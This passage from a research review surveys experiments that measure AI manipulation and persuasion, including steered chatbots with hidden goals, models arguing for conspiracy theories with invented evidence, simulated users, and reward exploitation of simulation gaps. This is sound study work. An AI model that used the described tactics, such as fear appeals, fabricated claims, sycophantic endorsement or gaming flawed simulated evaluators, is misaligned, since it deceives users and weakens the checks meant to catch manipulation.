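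The formula treats every ten-point change in belief alike, although some changes require stronger evidence than others. A move from 50 to 60 raises a person's odds from 1 to 1.5, so a Bayesian would need evidence 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A move from 89 to 99 raises the odds from about 8 to 99, which would take evidence about 12 times as likely. A researcher could measure the change in odds instead, but the result would then depend heavily on whether someone meant 98 or 99, and people probably don't use the scale that precisely.

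### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation in particular, and not just persuasion. They ran one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India), with 10,101 people in all. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave the rating again. The researchers divided people at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

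- **Explicit steering:** people talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Non-explicit steering:** people talked to the same model, again with a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- **Cards:** people turned over cards with information on them and didn't talk to a model.

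The cards also favoured one side, so they resemble the one-sided leaflet in the savers example more than the balanced one.

In the policy experiments, people rated their support for proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with milder or better-known side effects.

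Each person then had two chances to act on their view, one free and one that cost money. In the free one, they could sign a petition on the policy or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. In the other, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their chosen investments, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups and the investments didn't exist.

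Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change instead of averaging the shifts. A belief "flipped" if someone started on the opposite side of 50 from the system's goal and ended on the goal's side. It "strengthened" if someone started on the goal's side, or at exactly 50, and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These cut-offs discard a lot of information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 5 to 49 isn't counted at all.

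They reported the results as odds ratios. For example, in the policy experiments, 174 of the card readers flipped and 379 could have but didn't, which gives odds of 174/379 = 0.46. With non-explicit steering, 232 flipped and 276 didn't, so the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46 = 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards. An asterisk in the table marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

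| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
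| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a system's propensity, how often its messages contain manipulative cues, from its efficacy, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to it. They measured propensity only in the policy experiments, using another language model to look for eight kinds of cue. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the steering was explicit and in 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two kinds of steering didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

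The cues may still work. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of significantly more people than non-explicit steering did, and in health it did better on both measures of belief. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. But the researchers did not assign the cues at random within a conversation. The model may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make these appeals look ineffective even if they helped. The researchers also tested many such correlations without correcting for their number.

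People who talked to the non-explicitly steered model about supplements were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. This may be because the model was worse on this subject. People found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than on the other two subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging.

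The cards matter at least as much. In health they were reviews from a focus group, and 58% of the eligible readers strengthened their belief, compared with 17% in finance. With non-explicit steering by the chatbot, the figure was 50% in health and 42% in finance. The chatbot therefore strengthened beliefs more often in health, even though its odds ratio relative to the cards was only 0.73 there, compared with 3.53 in finance. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that the model was more persuasive about supplements. But someone who looked only at the odds ratios could easily conclude that the chatbot was more dangerous in finance, when the ratio was higher there because the cards were weaker.

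Each person saw only a petition that matched their final rating, and a signature counted only if the petition also matched the system's goal. The chatbot could raise the count just by moving more people's ratings past 50, even if it made nobody more willing to sign. If 50% of card readers and 60% of chatbot users ended up on the goal's side, and 70% of each of those groups signed, then 35% and 42% would have signed a petition that counted. That gives an odds ratio of 1.34, the same as the experiment found with explicit steering. The petition results may therefore add little evidence beyond the ratings.

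Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, they were more likely to take the actions offered, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Belief ratings from one country are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another. These comparisons combine the groups within each country, so they don't show that the chatbot itself had a different effect in India.

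Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because the changes could come from ordinary persuasion as well as from manipulative cues. They suggest that the model might have been so effective in finance partly because a conversation helped people understand the technical details.

### Equal shifts towards truth and falsehood

Two sets of experiments on conspiracy theories show why the size of a shift in belief can't settle this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory in their own words and explain their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more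 in the second.

This looks like rational persuasion. The chatbot responded to each person's own evidence, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading. In the 1.2% of cases where the theory was true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, the conversations didn't significantly reduce belief, although that estimate is very uncertain because so few people were involved.

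The exact figures may need small corrections. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public data contained extra rows from a coding error and that the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and the overall reduction in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

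Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then ran the experiment in both directions. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about some conspiracy theory, and randomly assigned each of them a chatbot that argued for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three studies as false. The studies used versions of the same model, GPT-4o, and gave these results:

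| Model | Arguing for the theory: shift (false claims) | Arguing against it: shift (false claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 13.6 (26.5%) | 12.1 (11.8%) |
| Standard safeguards, free to invent evidence | 11.9 (22.8%) | 12.9 (4.5%) |
| Standard safeguards, told to use only true claims | 4.6 (5.9%) | 11.0 (4.0%) |

In the first two rows, the chatbot spread false beliefs about as effectively as it corrected them, so a regulator who saw only a shift of 12 or 13 points couldn't tell which it had done.

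Measuring whether people moved towards the truth wouldn't be enough either. In the first row, the chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories also made false claims 11.8% of the time. Anyone convinced by these claims ended up closer to the truth, but for bad reasons.

A chatbot can mislead people with accurate facts, as the bank's assistant did with the 18% year, so checking each claim isn't enough to show whether it misled them. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Asking people what they thought of the arguments wouldn't have helped either, because in the first study they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories higher for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5) than the one that debunked them (3.84).

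The model's behaviour can also change the result. In a fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when instructed to promote a theory. GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

### Information as the main lever

A large shift in belief would at least be suspicious if chatbots mostly changed minds through flattery or fear. The best evidence about what causes these shifts comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, and the researchers compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

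Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values moved opinions less than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only about 0.4 points overall.

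The most effective method therefore resembles giving people reasons, but the claims were less accurate when the chatbot made more of them. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. With these combinations, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

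The inaccuracy was probably a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the reference reasoner. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which would leave about 25 seconds to check each of 22 claims. Someone with a few hours and a search engine would find that several claims are wrong and trust the others less. If that person is the standard, part of the shift in belief depends on lack of time. But for a reasoner with the same nine minutes, accepting an argument supported by so many claims may be quite reasonable.

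### Taking away the shortfall

A researcher could estimate how much of a shift depends on faulty reasoning by giving people the information they lacked and measuring their belief again. Costello and colleagues did something close to this, mainly for ethical reasons. After the chatbot with its safeguards removed had argued for a theory, a second chatbot told people which of its claims were false. Average belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the warnings about tactics removed 12.0 points of the 15.3-point shift.

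Neither figure measures manipulation directly. The correction was itself an argument against the theory, and warnings could make people distrust good arguments along with bad ones. The fourth study by Costello and colleagues partly addresses this, because people whose chatbot had argued against a theory also received the correction, and their change of belief persisted afterwards. We would expect this if the correction removed only unsupported shifts, but also if the second chatbot pushed everyone away from conspiracy theories. A better test would include theories that are true, so that an honest correction would sometimes have to raise belief.

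### Threats to the ratings

All of this assumes that the ratings record what people believe, and there are several reasons why they might not.

Asking people to rate a belief both before and after a conversation can affect the second rating. A person who first said 40 may stick to 40 to seem consistent, or the question may prompt her to think harder than she otherwise would. People who give extreme ratings also tend to give less extreme ones the next time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about fifteen other well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Ratings of the theories that people initially believed fell by 9.4 points after the debunking, but also by 3.3 points in the control group.

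A control group that answers the same questions twice therefore removes most of this problem. The 2026 experiments had no such group, because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked about something else. Researchers can also question a random half of the participants only after the conversation. If their answers match those of the other half, the first question did not affect the later answers.

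**Earlier questions and wording.** In the first 2024 study, people rated the fifteen conspiracy theories before they were asked to describe one they believed, and 72.2% described one. The researchers worried that the list had suggested theories to people. In the second study they dropped the list and reworded the question, and the figure was 64.6%. Because both changed at once, we can't tell which change accounts for the difference.

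Wording can also affect the estimated shift. A language model summarised each person's theory in one sentence for them to rate, and belief in these summaries fell by 16.8 points. For 303 people whose theory closely resembled one on the standard list, belief measured with the list's wording fell by 12.0 points. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Averaging over several phrasings can easily reduce the effect of wording, and Hackenburg and colleagues used three statements for each issue.

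**Demand effects** occur when people guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. If a chatbot spends eight minutes attacking someone's theory and the survey then asks about it again, the hoped-for answer is easy to guess. Costello and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this isn't a serious problem in online experiments. They also point to their fourth study, in which people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the proportion of people who would share a post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for the theory raised this proportion by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant, even though three of the four models had raised belief considerably. If people were only trying to please the researchers, their willingness to share such a post should have risen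 along with their reported belief.

This is suggestive but not decisive, since someone might willingly move a slider for a researcher and still not want to look foolish in public. A more direct check is to tell some participants which answer the researchers hope for, without giving any arguments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues included such a group in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, telling its members only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. If people who heard the arguments changed their beliefs more than this group did, the difference is hard to attribute to politeness.

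Tasks that cost money also help, and they show smaller effects than the ratings do. In Google DeepMind's finance experiments, the odds ratios were 3.05 and 3.44 for flipped beliefs but only 1.38 and 1.52 for staking the bonus. However, the sums were tiny compared with a person's savings.

Without a follow-up, researchers can't tell whether a change of belief lasts. A change that disappears by the next morning matters less than a lasting one, unless the person has already acted on it, for example by moving money. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no significant return toward people's original beliefs after ten days or two months, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Akbulut and colleagues didn't follow up with participants.

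Researchers can test whether a true or harmless belief lasts by paying for a second survey. This may not be possible for harmful beliefs, because researchers who have just convinced someone of a false conspiracy theory can't ethically leave them believing it for two months. In the 2026 experiments, researchers corrected everyone within minutes, so the results show that people can abandon a new false belief straight away, but not what happens to a belief that nobody corrects.

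A survey can miss changes in beliefs it doesn't ask about. The saver's assistant might leave her rating of the fund at 40 while convincing her that she is bad with money and should leave decisions to the bank. A survey about funds would record no change. Such side effects do occur. Debunking one theory lowered people's average belief in the fifteen others by 3.1 points, while that average rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Promoting one theory raised belief in others that the chatbot hadn't mentioned.

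Letting people name the belief themselves, as both conspiracy studies did, avoids missing the one they care about most, but it doesn't help with beliefs that first come up during the conversation. To measure those, a researcher could list the claims the system made in the transcripts, then randomly assign new participants to talk to either the same system or a control and ask them afterwards how strongly they believe each claim. Participants wouldn't need to rate the claims beforehand, because the control group shows what people would have believed otherwise. This method would probably detect the effect of claims about fees or managers that the assistant makes to many savers, but it would be much less likely to detect the effect of something it told only one saver about herself.

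## Language models as stand-ins for the human user

Experiments on belief sometimes need tens of thousands of people, and a developer would have to recruit more for every new version of an assistant. The results also don't provide a rule for predicting what a new person will believe after the assistant's next reply. A language model might help with both problems because it can play the saver as easily as the bank's assistant.

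The proposal is to use such a simulated user wherever nobody can write down a human model, and to count as manipulative whatever influences it in the wrong way. In the bounded-rationality schema, the simulated saver would supply H(m), the person's response to a message. The same model could supply R(m), the reference reasoner's response, if instructed to check every claim and take its time. If the simulated saver buys the expensive fund and the careful version doesn't, the message has exploited a shortfall in the saver's reasoning.

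In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed AI assistants to steer simulated users towards poor decisions, for instance on whether to report wrongdoing at work. When the assistant could plan ahead and had an extra round of conversation, the users accepted its advice in 36% of scenarios, compared with 15% without the extra round. Pi and colleagues conclude that longer conversations make manipulation more effective, but this applies to people only if they would have responded as the simulated users did.

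### What a stand-in has to get right

A stand-in should at least match the average human response. If real savers are, on average, 65% confident in the fund after talking to the assistant, simulated savers should average close to 65% too.

A simulated user should also respond to changes in the assistant's message as a real user would. A simulated saver who ended up at 65 whatever the assistant said would give the right average but be useless for testing, because replacing a misleading reply with an honest one would have no effect on her.

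Finally, the stand-in should make the same mistakes as people, and for the same reasons. Suppose that mentioning the year in which the fund returned 18% raises confidence by 15 points among both real and simulated savers. The real savers have anchored on the number, while the simulated savers have taken it as evidence that the managers are skilled. If the assistant then adds that the fund averaged 5% over ten years, the simulated savers may change their minds at once while the anchor still affects the real ones. Applying the definition to the simulated savers would then wrongly classify the reply as not manipulative.

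Small errors matter much more once a developer trains a system against the stand-in. Suppose the bank penalises its assistant whenever a reply misleads the simulated saver, and the simulation is correct for 98 of 100 possible replies. The other two raise real savers' confidence by 20 unjustified points but don't affect the simulated saver. For a reply picked at random, the simulation is off by only 0.4 points on average. But if the assistant is also rewarded for selling the fund, training will tend to favour those two replies, because they sell the fund without incurring the penalty, and the simulation is off by 20 points for each of them. Similarly, the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on one kind of learner exploited that learner's particular weaknesses and did much worse against another kind.

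### PersuasionTrace

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, built a more structured stand-in and collected human data to compare it with. On their platform, PersuasionTrace, people report how much they agree with a proposition before the conversation, after each message from the persuader, and after the conversation, so researchers can see when people changed their minds.

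The researchers analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person in the United States. GPT-5 tried to persuade each person, with permission to lie and instructions to build rapport. It argued for a proposition if the person initially rated it 50 or below, and against it otherwise. Some people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Most of the others discussed a set proposition, such as "Social media are making people stupid." People moved further in GPT-5's direction than a control group did, although that group had only nine members.

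To look for patterns over time, Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 84 conversations about the social media proposition into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The 40 in the other moved by about 44 points, with a large shift early on and then a partial drift back. The researchers chose the number of clusters in advance, and they say the total amount of movement largely accounts for the split, so these may not be two distinct types of people. But the average over all 84 is about 23 points, and a simulated user who always moved by that amount would match the average while resembling few of the participants.

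Their own simulated user keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs like the saver's beliefs about the fund and its managers. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four beliefs that bear on the proposition and draws arrows between them. A second model scores every combination of true and false beliefs, and the researchers convert the scores into probabilities. They then drop beliefs that don't lead to the proposition, which leaves 3.45 per network on average.
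2. The user gets a starting belief and one of three personas, which respond to logic, to emotion or to the speaker's authority.
3. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims. It estimates which beliefs each claim bears on, how strongly the claim supports the persuader's side, and how much it relies on logic, emotion and authority.
4. A fixed rule updates the beliefs.
5. A language model writes the user's reply, based on the new beliefs and the conversation so far.

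The rule in step 4 calculates a multiplier for each claim and each belief it bears on:

f = (φ / 3) × r

u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

multiplier = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1 / (1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

Here φ is the claim's force for this persona, r is its relevance to the belief, and p is its support for the persuader's side, where 0.5 is neutral. The program multiplies the probability of every state in which the belief is true by this number, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

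Suppose a simulated saver thinks there is a 40% chance that the fund's managers are skilled. As before, she gives the fund a 70% chance of beating the index fund if they are skilled and a 20% chance if they aren't, so she gives it a 40% chance overall. The assistant then mentions the 18% year. If φ = 2, r = 0.75 and p = 0.9, then f = 0.5, u = 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.4. Her belief that the managers are skilled rises to (0.4 × 1.4) / (0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6) = 0.48, and the overall chance she gives the fund of beating the index fund rises from 40% to 44%.

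This human model is explicit, so anyone can see which belief a message changed. An auditor could use it to look for a shortfall by sending the same message to the emotional and logical personas and comparing the results. But the logical persona responds to anything that looks like reasoning, including a statistic like the 18% year. The rule doesn't check whether a claim is true or representative, so a misleading choice of facts could move both personas equally and escape notice.

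Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler simulated users. Both were language models given a prompt, and one of the prompts also described the network.

| | People | Network | Plain model | Model told about the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Error in predicting particular people | 0.1507 | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |
| Difference in movement when the persuader argues for or against | Not tested | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
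| Movement from repetition, minus movement from GPT-5's arguments | Not tested | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of the repeating persuader among six | Not tested | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

The last two rows concern a persuader that only repeats "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The other five persuaders in the ranking were language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who relied on the plain simulated user would have concluded that repetition was more persuasive than four of those models. In one conversation about internet censorship, the plain simulated user's belief rose from 3% to 92% with the repeating persuader but stayed at 3% with GPT-5.

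The network avoids this absurd result, but probably because of how the researchers designed it. A bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority, so it has little effect under the update rule. The researchers tried the repeating persuader only on simulated users, so we don't know how much it would influence people. The test is better at exposing bad simulated users than at confirming good ones.

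The human-likeness scores come from GPT-5.4, which read the conversations and belief ratings. They show that a language model rates the network's conversations as human-like, which is weaker evidence than a match with human behaviour. The prediction errors compare simulated users with particular people who had similar starting beliefs, but they cover only one proposition, and the best and worst simulated users differ by just 0.0025. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal. All three simulated users also have lower errors than the human figure, which comes from using one person's result to predict another's. A middling guess is often closer to a given person's result than another person's result is, so the lower errors don't show that the simulated users are more human than people.

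The network also leaves out trust that develops in a relationship, threats to a person's identity, and other social and emotional influences. If an assistant spent weeks befriending the saver, her simulated counterpart would not trust it any more than before. Other simulated users do include such states. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users a record of moods, goals and trust that changes with every turn. It describes these entries as control variables, not measurements of a real user's mind, so the simulated trust may not change as a person's would.

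### Comparisons with real users

Several studies from 2026 compared simulated users directly with people. In the broadest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same assistant. An index from 0 to 100 combined the customers' behaviour, their ratings of the assistant and the assistant's success. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user scored 76.0.

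The simulated customers tended to be more polite than people, give more information upfront and complain less. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". In a small follow-up, they used their findings to write a more realistic prompt for one simulated user, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

How well simulated users match people also varies between groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An audit for manipulation that relies on them could therefore miss harm to particular groups. In the same study, changing which model played the shopper moved the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

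The people in both studies were playing roles, so they had no decision of their own to make. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI assistant and parents of adult children, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of these conversations, a language model read the conversation up to that point and wrote the parent's next message. Another model rated this message and the real one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

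The simulated messages averaged only 0.09 too high for parents who eventually paid, but 0.40 too high for those who didn't. The parents who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked about the price.

The error was largest after a sales pitch, when real parents considered buying 45.3% of the time and simulated parents 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A system trained to sell to these simulated parents would learn to pitch too much. An auditor using the simulated parents to look for manipulation would overestimate how well pitching works and could miss tactics that work only on real people.

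Chen also told the simulated parents that they could be bored or impatient. This nearly removed the average error, but mostly by making everyone more resistant. Eventual buyers were now 0.19 too low and non-buyers were still 0.10 too high. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so the simulation was not much better at predicting who would walk away. The study covers only one service, and language models classified all the messages, though the same pattern appeared with a model from another company.

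Simulated users can also resist for the wrong reasons. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed an opinion of the user's. Among those who replied, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulated user based on a GPT-6 model called Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. What mattered more to Luna was whether the assistant was right:

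| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Simulated users who pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user and was wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed a correct opinion | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed an incorrect opinion | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row matters for testing sycophancy. When an assistant endorses a false belief, most real users accept the endorsement, but this simulated user often corrects the belief it is supposed to hold. A delusional spiral that could trap a person might then end after a few turns in a test. Huang didn't plan this analysis in advance, and a language model judged who was right. Two Claude models came closer to people in how differently they responded to challenges and endorsements, but both pushed back far more often overall. The results depend on the model, so each simulated user needs its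 own check.

The bank's assistant could also exploit people's tendency to defer to confident speakers. An earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. measured this tendency by showing people the beginning of an AI's answer and asking whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave language models the same choice. For college mathematics, people chose to rely on strongly confident answers 90.1% of the time and on hesitant ones 14.6% of the time. Phi-3.5 mini did so 94.8% and 83.3% of the time, and Mistral 7B 9.9% and 0% of the time. Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did, but the difference was much smaller.

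A different method with larger models worked better, but the best model was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, it was off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human experiment would be off by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would be off by only 4.6. They tested older open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

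### When changing the message changes the person

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that changing the message given to a simulated person also changes who the model is simulating. For example, an experiment might give half of its simulated savers a balanced leaflet and the other half a sales pitch. By their argument, it would be a mistake to attribute any difference in the savers' confidence to the pitch alone, even though all the savers start from the same description.

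A description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from context. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the model may reply as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks more generally, it may reply as someone less active. This is presumably because athletes in the model's training text are more likely to have technical conversations about exercise.

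Write L for the description, x for a complete person who fits it, and a for the message. In a real randomised experiment, the average response to a message is

sum over x of (response of x to a) × P(x | L)

In a simulated experiment, it is

sum over x of (response of x to a) × P(x | a, L)

The extra a in the second formula means that the mix of people depends on the message. Suppose bold savers are 60% confident in the fund after the leaflet, cautious savers are 40% confident, and the pitch would leave everyone 10 points more confident than the leaflet. With equal numbers of each, average confidence should be 50% after the leaflet and 60% after the pitch. But if the pitch makes the model play a bold saver 80% of the time, the average after the pitch is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. The pitch then appears to add 16 points, but 6 of them come from the change in the mix of savers. This is called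 confounding, and the simulation resembles an observational study in which people chose for themselves between a leaflet and a sales meeting.

The researchers test for this by asking simulated users about things the message couldn't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between the two groups, the model is simulating different people. The researchers found such differences in an opinion survey and in conversations about books and films, though two of the smaller or older models showed little difference for films.

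Lin and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. They ask the simulated users for more personal details, add these to the description in both groups, and rerun the experiment. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the groups less alike. Details related to the topic helped more, and the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds before levelling off. For the savers, useful details might include their attitude to risk and their experience of investing. But the method didn't work for every model, and it can't rule out other differences between the groups.

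This problem affects any definition that compares a person with a baseline, because the comparison assumes the same person, or at least similar people, on both sides. The network in PersuasionTrace is less exposed because it stores the starting beliefs as numbers that a new message can't change. But a language model still rates the force of each claim, and those ratings could vary with the context.

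### Human limits and their traces

A person may miss a flaw in an argument because she is tired, has forgotten an earlier claim, or has only nine minutes to read twenty arguments. A language model simulating her has none of these limits. It was trained on text by people who had them, but it isn't clear whether that is enough for it to miss the flaws she would miss.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that it isn't, at least for well-known strategic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Yet people often reject offers below about 30%. Teo writes the human choice as the textbook solution plus a correction:

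y_human = y_strategic + δ

On this view, δ comes from people's bounded rationality. A language model doesn't need their shortcuts because it can retrieve the textbook solution from its training data, so its δ should be close to zero. If so, better prompts might make a model imitate a particular bias but wouldn't give it the limits that produce human biases in general.

Some of the evidence Teo collects supports this. In one study of the ultimatum game, models with stronger reasoning gave results closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour. But other studies in the collection found human-like patterns. For example, GPT-4 showed the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder at an auction pays too much because the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the item's value.

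One result seems to contradict the explanation outright. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook solution is to betray the other player, but GPT-3.5 strayed further from it than people did, cooperating 65% of the time compared with their 37%. The plain simulated users that gave in to mere repetition weren't behaving like perfect reasoners either. The evidence therefore supports the explanation less well than it supports Teo's conclusion that models are unreliable substitutes for people.

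Language models could work as stand-ins because a stand-in only has to make the same errors as people, whatever causes them. People's mistakes show up in what they write, and a model that predicts human text well has to predict many of those mistakes. The neural networks of Dezfouli and colleagues had no human memory or attention, but they predicted people's choices well enough for an adversary to exploit new players.

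However, those networks had learned from hundreds of people playing the same game, whereas a chatbot simulating a saver may be given only a one-paragraph description. It may well reproduce a bias that psychologists have written about at length, such as anchoring, and still miss a weakness that nobody has described. A system trained to influence people could find such a weakness. Teo proposes testing, among other things, whether a bias survives rewording. If a simulated saver anchors on the 18% year in a textbook-style question but not when the same figure comes up in conversation, it has probably learned the example rather than the bias.

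### Screening and stress tests

Simulated users are still useful for finding problems that people can then investigate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 possible scripts for its assistant, 50 of which would mislead real savers. A simulated saver flags 100 scripts, including 30 of the 50. Testing those 100 on people costs a tenth as much as testing all 1,000 and finds 30 bad scripts, compared with about 5 in a random sample of 100. But 20 bad scripts remain among the 900 that weren't flagged, so passing the simulated test doesn't by itself show that a script is safe.

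This kind of screening works only if the simulated user does better than chance, and Wang and Hu conclude that their results don't establish even this for reliance on AI answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. The smaller set should include easy and hard tasks and, for manipulation, some scripts that the simulated user passed, so that researchers can find out what it misses.

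Stress tests depend less on simulated users reacting realistically. A tester can simulate users who are lonely, hurried or easily impressed, and see whether the assistant invents a deadline or plays on their guilt. The transcript is evidence of what the assistant does, even if no real person would have reacted quite as the simulated user did. Such tests can therefore help measure the assistant's propensity to manipulate, provided real users might plausibly have similar conversations. They also avoid exposing vulnerable people to harm.

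Efficacy depends entirely on how the user responds. For now, a simulated user's change of belief can't show how much a message would change people's beliefs, or that a system is safe to release. Using that change in a training objective is also risky, because training would reward the system for exploiting any difference between the simulated user and a person.

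## Detecting language that exploits biases

A transcript shows what an assistant wrote, whether a person or a program was replying, so many researchers look for manipulation in the text itself. They list manipulative techniques, and then people or a language model mark where these appear. The method needs no human model, no baseline and no record of what the user believed, and it takes little enough compute to run on every reply that a bank's assistant sends.

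### Lists of techniques

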